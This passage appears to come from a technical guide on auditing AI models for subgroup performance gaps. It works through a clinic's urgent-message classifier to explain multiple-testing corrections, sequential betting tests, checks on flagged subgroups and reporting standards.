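Splitting the data reduces the number of subgroups to test, but leaves less data for both the search and the test. Suppose only one subgroup has a real disparity, and its estimated gap has a standard error of 1 percentage point with all the data. With half the data, the standard error is 1.41 points. The table assumes that the subgroups are independent, that the chance of any false flag is 5%, and that the evaluator who splits the data tests the five worst subgroups from the search.

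| Subgroups searched | Gap detected 80% of the time: all data | Gap detected 80% of the time: split | Margin below the estimate: all data | Margin below the estimate: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 points | 4.7 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 5.3 points | 3.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 6.2 points | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.3 points |

Using all the data detects smaller gaps than splitting it, even in very large searches, because splitting leaves only half the data for finding the subgroup before it can be tested. But if the search was large, splitting gives a more precise estimate for a subgroup that reaches the test.

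The two approaches also support different claims. After splitting, the evaluator can make claims about the subgroups that passed the test, but not about the rest. Bounds for every subgroup also allow a claim such as "no subgroup in this collection has a gap above 8 points", which an evaluator needs to certify a model. A p-value from a scan supports less than either, because it is evidence that the model's errors aren't all due to chance but doesn't bound the size of the disparity.

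Splitting the data works with any search method, including a person reading the model's mistakes, whereas simultaneous bounds require the evaluator to define the collection of possible subgroups in advance. Cherian and Candès recommend splitting when the evaluator wants to flag problems in an unlimited collection. One part of the data can train a decision tree that divides cases into simple subgroups, and the other part can test those subgroups.

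### Images and text without labeled traits

All these methods need a table of traits, which photographs and free text usually lack. In slice discovery, a program instead converts each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists, and then looks for clusters with many failures. A person or a language model then describes what the inputs in each cluster have in common.

The description of a cluster can also be wrong. Suppose a program finds a cluster of 40 messages to the clinic, 12 of which the model missed, and a reviewer describes them as "dictated by phone". To check the description, the evaluator can ask people who haven't seen the model's results to pick out dictated messages from a new sample. If the model misses only 3% of those, either the cluster was due to chance or the description is wrong.

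The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by also checking the new messages that fall in the original cluster. If the model misses 25% of them, the problem is probably real and the reviewer has misidentified its cause. The clinic could then look for a better description, such as messages that mention several medicines. If the model misses only 3% of the new messages in the cluster as well, the original cluster was probably noise.

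A useful description should also help someone fix the problem. The clinic could test this by giving one team the descriptions and another team randomly chosen missed messages, then comparing how well each team predicts failures on new messages.

### Choosing which cases to query

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query to a model, and can save money by choosing queries carefully. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 urgent messages ranked by urgency score, and knows that the model marks every message below some unknown cut-off as routine. The auditor can query the middle message, then the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten queries are enough to find the cut-off and work out the model's decision on all 1,000 messages.

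*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents ALeBi, a method for more complex cases. The auditor starts with a pool of inputs and chooses queries that reveal how the model's decisions differ between groups, without trying to reconstruct the whole model. ALeBi then estimates the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. The auditor has to name the groups in advance, but the search can reveal which kinds of input within them produce the greatest differences. In the clinic, the groups could be the four combinations of age and language. Because ALeBi measures the difference between two groups, it would show the 8-point disparity but not the 3-point interaction.

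Apart from a constant factor, the number of queries never needs to exceed:

(D + ln(4/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it, and D measures how complex the differences between groups could be. Halving ε roughly doubles this limit, whereas random sampling would need four times as many queries. Ajarra and Basu also prove that for some kinds of model, no auditor can avoid this growth in queries as ε shrinks.

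The saving depends on knowing what kinds of rule the model could be using. This is realistic for a simple credit-scoring formula, but much less so for a language model that reads free text. The chosen queries are also not a random sample, so the auditor can't use their raw failure rate to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

A company that knows it is under audit might change its answers to hide a disparity. Ajarra and Basu propose a version of ALeBi that tolerates some false answers, as long as the chance of a false answer to each comparison is below one half. The number of extra queries the auditor then needs depends on how often the company answers falsely.

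## Confirming a flagged subgroup and reporting it

Suppose a search of the clinic's data flags older non-native writers because the model missed 14 of their 100 urgent messages. The comparison group's failure rate is 2%, so the gap is 12 percentage points. Before acting on the gap, the evaluator should check whether it appears in new data and what else could explain it.

### Testing the subgroup again

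A search tends to exaggerate the gaps it finds, so the evaluator draws 300 new urgent messages from the same group. The model misses 30 of them, a failure rate of 10% with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. The gap is now 8 points, down from 12. The audit should report the results from both samples and use the second as its estimate. Combining the samples would give a failure rate of 11%, which is probably still too high.

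The new sample has to be large enough to detect a smaller gap than the first sample did. By the formula given earlier, detecting a 12-point gap takes about 76 messages from each group. If the true gap is 8 points, a test with that many messages would detect it only 56% of the time, and the evaluator might wrongly dismiss the finding.

The new messages should come from new patients, and the evaluator should run the same version of the model with the same prompt. An evaluator who retests several flagged subgroups still needs a correction such as Holm's, but across only those subgroups. If no new cases exist, the evaluator should report the finding as unconfirmed.

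### Other explanations for the gap

The subgroup's messages may be harder. Suppose the model misses 1% of clear urgent messages and 13% of vague ones, whoever writes them. Suppose vague messages make up a twelfth of the urgent messages from younger native writers, a quarter of those from younger non-native writers, a third of those from older native writers and three quarters of those from older non-native writers. The failure rates are then 2%, 4%, 5% and 10%, as in the clinic's table.

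To check for this, doctors can rate how clear each message is without knowing who wrote it, and the evaluator can compare groups within each rating. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) includes a fairness definition of this kind, which compares groups only among cases that share "legitimate factors". Deciding which factors are legitimate is hard. If people write vaguely because they are using a second language, adjusting for vagueness would hide part of the problem. Even if vagueness explains the whole gap, the model still misses one in ten of this group's urgent messages, and the clinic would need a different fix, such as having the model ask a follow-up question whenever a message is vague.

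A third trait could be responsible for the failures. Perhaps relatives write many of the messages, and the model handles messages like "my mother has chest pain" badly. The evaluator can rewrite some of these messages in the first person and see whether the failures disappear.

The doctors' labels may be wrong. If doctors struggle to understand a message, they may call it urgent to be safe. Suppose the model appears to miss 100 of 1,000 "urgent" messages from older non-native writers, but 50 of those 100 are really routine. The model was right about those 50, so its true failure rate is 50 in 950, or 5.3%, rather than 10%. Other doctors should re-read a sample from every group without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include successes and messages first labeled routine, because re-reading only the failures can lower the measured failure rate but never raise it.

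Label errors can change the measured interaction even when they are equally common in every group. If 1% of the "urgent" messages in each cell are really routine and the model classifies them as routine, the additive interaction stays at about 3 points, but the ratio of failure ratios rises from 1 to 1.1.

Errors in recording traits usually make an interaction look smaller. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 urgent messages in the proportions given earlier, and its records give the wrong language group for 10% of them. Because native writers are much more common, half the people recorded as non-native would be native writers, and the apparent interaction would fall from 3 points to about 1.5. But such errors can also create an apparent interaction, for example if staff correct a patient's language record only after a complaint about a missed message.

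### Differing effects and causal interaction

VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, distinguishes effect modification from causal interaction, which researchers often confuse. Effect modification means that the effect of one intervention differs between groups. Causal interaction means that the joint effect of two interventions differs from what their separate effects predict.

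The earlier example of housing and employment could be effect modification without causal interaction. A blood-pressure drug whose effect differs by hair color could be another example if hair color is only a sign of the genes responsible, because dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works.

An interaction can also exist when subgroups appear to show the same effect. VanderWeele imagines a weight-loss drug that works better when children exercise. If the children who exercise more also eat more sugar, the drug's effect could look the same in active and inactive children.

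What an evaluator can conclude from the clinic's 3-point interaction depends on where the traits come from.

| Source of the traits | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' records | The gap between native and non-native writers is 3 points wider among older people | Whether age or language causes the failures |
| Age from records; the evaluator randomly chooses which messages to rewrite in standard English | Rewriting prevents more failures among older writers | Whether age itself is the reason |
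| The evaluator assigns both traits in the prompt | The two cues together cause more failures than their separate effects predict | How often the model fails real older non-native writers |

The second design is enough to decide whose messages to rewrite first. Claiming that the traits themselves interact requires either the third design, such as the counterfactual quartets described earlier, or data adjusted for everything that confounds the effect of either trait.

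### Judging the harm

A confirmed gap may still be too small to act on. Tang and colleagues compare the lower end of a one-sided confidence interval for the gap with the tolerance, the largest gap considered acceptable. If the lower end is above the tolerance, the audit has shown a violation. If it is above zero but below the tolerance, the audit has shown a disparity but has not shown that it is unacceptable.

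With 1,000 messages in each cell of the clinic's table, the 8-point gap has a 95% lower bound of about 6.3 points, which is above a tolerance of 5. The 3-point interaction has a lower bound of about 0.7, which is evidence of an interaction but doesn't establish that it reaches the 2 points at which the clinic planned to act.

Statistical evidence also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose an audit confirms two problems at the clinic.

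| | Missed urgent messages from older non-native writers | Routine messages from younger native writers marked urgent |
|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Extra failures per year | 8 | 240 |
| Consequence of each | A patient may wait a day for urgent care | A nurse spends two minutes on the message |
| Available fix | A nurse reads all 1,000 of the group's messages | A higher pass mark for urgency, which would miss more urgent messages |

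The clinic should fix the first problem, because it could lead to a death and fixing it would take about 33 hours. The clinic could reasonably leave the second problem alone. The second has stronger evidence and many more failures, but it takes up only eight hours of a nurse's time a year.

### Auditing one version after another

Suppose the clinic's vendor updates the model every month, and the evaluator runs a new test at the 5% significance level on each version. If no version has a problem and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is 46%. If the evaluator tested ten subgroups per version, there would be an average of six false flags a year.

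The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, and rerunning it each month could reverse earlier decisions. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, review methods that set the significance level for each test using only past results. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides the 5% into ever smaller shares for future tests. This limits the family-wise error rate but soon makes real problems hard to detect. In their simulations of 1,000 tests, alpha-spending detected fewer than 20% of real effects.

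Other methods limit the false discovery rate and become more lenient after each flag, because one false flag is a smaller share of a longer list. One of these, called LOND, appears in Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*. The level for test number t is:

5% × (share for test t) × (flags so far + 1)

The evaluator fixes the shares in advance, and they must add up to no more than 1. The table uses shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, 1/30 and 1/42, which follow the formula 1/(t(t + 1)). The p-values are invented.

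| Version | p-value | Alpha-spending level | LOND level | LOND flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | No |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | No |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.0017 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0012 | 0.0048 | No |

Uncorrected 5% tests would flag five versions, LOND flags three and alpha-spending flags one.

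LOND's guarantee depends on the same conditions as Benjamini–Hochberg's, so it may not hold if the evaluator reuses the same messages for every version. A stricter variant keeps the guarantee under any dependence between the tests, but here it would flag only version 1. LOND also becomes stricter during a run of good results. If the first 19 versions pass, flagging version 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0001, so the evaluator could miss a sudden failure. Starting a new sequence each year would avoid this, but the 5% limit would then apply to each year separately.

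Small losses can also add up without any single version looking bad. Suppose the clinic accepts an update if its failure rate is at most 1 percentage point above the previous version's. After five updates, the rate for older non-native writers could rise from 10% to 15%. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. It occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval policies, and controlling errors across the whole series of updates reduced it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) cautions that the guarantees of such online methods hold only if the data don't drift over time. The clinic should also compare every update with the first version.

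### Tests that can stop at any time

Evaluators may want to check the results for one version as they arrive. With an ordinary test, this can also cause false flags, because someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually see it fall below 0.05 even if nothing is wrong.

Chugg and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each round uses one urgent message from an older non-native writer and one from a younger native writer. Before seeing the results, the evaluator bets half the stake that the model will miss the first message and not the second. The stake grows by half if that happens, halves if the model misses only the second message, and otherwise stays the same.

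If the two failure rates are equal, the bets neither gain nor lose on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every round and flag the group once the stake reaches 20. If the evaluator loses one early bet, the stake is 19.2 after nine wins, and the tenth win raises it to 28.8, which ends the test. With the clinic's failure rates, the test takes 110 to 125 pairs of messages on average, though a single audit can take much longer. In the full method, the size of the bet adapts to earlier results.

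A tolerance makes the test slower. Showing that the 8-point gap exceeds 5 points would take about 700 pairs, even with the best fixed bet. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) used a different sequential test and found that audits often ended without a conclusion when the gap was close to the tolerance.

If the evaluator keeps the same stake through several updates, a flag tells them that some version treated the groups unequally, but not which one. To find out, the evaluator can start a new stake for each version. Xu and Ramdas's method, e-LOND, then flags a version when its stake reaches 1 divided by its LOND level. With one earlier flag, version 3 would need a stake of 120. The method works even if the evaluator reuses the same messages, but not if the vendor has trained the model on them.

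Betting also lets an evaluator choose the next subgroup after seeing earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model meets a minimum score in every sufficiently large subgroup. Suppose the minimum is 90% accuracy and the evaluator bets that a subgroup's accuracy is 70%. Each failure triples the stake and each success cuts it by about 22%, so three failures in a row are enough for a flag. The test sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases. If the evaluator finds nothing, that is evidence that the model has no weak subgroup only if the search would eventually have found one had it existed.

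To compare a new version with the old one, doctors need to label only the messages on which the two disagree. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or made no important difference. A language model first judges every answer, and human labels then correct its errors. The method also sends people some answers that the judge is confident about. A common alternative rarely does this, and it needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. When such answers are rarely checked, a single judging error found among them counts for so much that the evaluator can place only small bets.

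### A table that readers can check

Knol and VanderWeele, in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, ask researchers to report each group's result relative to one reference group, the effect of each trait within levels of the other, the interaction on both scales with confidence intervals, and the variables they adjusted for. They cite a survey of 225 studies, of which only 11% reported both the separate effects and the joint effect. Most used several reference groups, which makes it impossible to calculate the interaction.

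For the clinic, with 1,000 urgent messages in each cell, the report would look like this. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Native writers | Non-native writers | Effect of non-native writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20 failures, 980 successes; 2% (reference) | 40 failures, 960 successes; 4%; ratio 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) | +2 points (0.5 to 3.5); ratio 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) |
| Older | 50 failures, 950 successes; 5%; ratio 2.5 (1.5 to 4.2) | 100 failures, 900 successes; 10%; ratio 5.0 (3.1 to 8.0) | +5 points (2.7 to 7.3); ratio 2.0 (1.4 to 2.8) |
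| Effect of older age | +3 points (1.4 to 4.6); ratio 2.5 (1.5 to 4.2) | +6 points (3.8 to 8.2); ratio 2.5 (1.8 to 3.6) | |

| Measure of interaction | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive interaction | 3 points | 0.3 to 5.7 | 0.03 |
| RERI | 1.5 | 0.2 to 2.8 | 0.03 |
| Ratio of failure ratios | 1.0 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 1.0 |

Adjusted for: nothing.

The interval for the additive interaction comes from its standard error of 1.4 points, calculated as before. The interval for the ratio is wide enough to include a substantial interaction on that scale in either direction.

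Wording matters when the intervals are wide. Knol and VanderWeele report a RERI of 1.14, with an interval from −0.57 to 2.85, in an example about vitamin E, a gene variant and prostate cancer. They describe this as "some indications" of a positive interaction, but "unresolved" seems more accurate.

For an audit, the evaluator should also report the model version, the test dates, whether the plan listed the subgroup in advance, the number of subgroups tested, and the correction used. If a search found the subgroup, the evaluator should show the first estimate next to the one from new data.

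### Questions for judging an audit

- Did the evaluator choose the definition of failure, the comparison group and the scale before seeing the results?
- How many subgroups did the evaluator examine, including any the report leaves out, and how did the evaluator correct for that number?
- Does the report give the number of cases and failures in every cell?
- If the report claims an interaction, did the test allow for the traits' separate effects?
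- Did the gap appear again in new data, and how much did it shrink?
- Who checked the labels, and did they know the model's answers?
- Did the traits come from records or from the evaluator's prompts, and do the conclusions fit that source?
- Does the report separate subgroups that passed from those with too few cases to test?
- How many earlier versions of the model did the evaluator test, and did the correction cover them?
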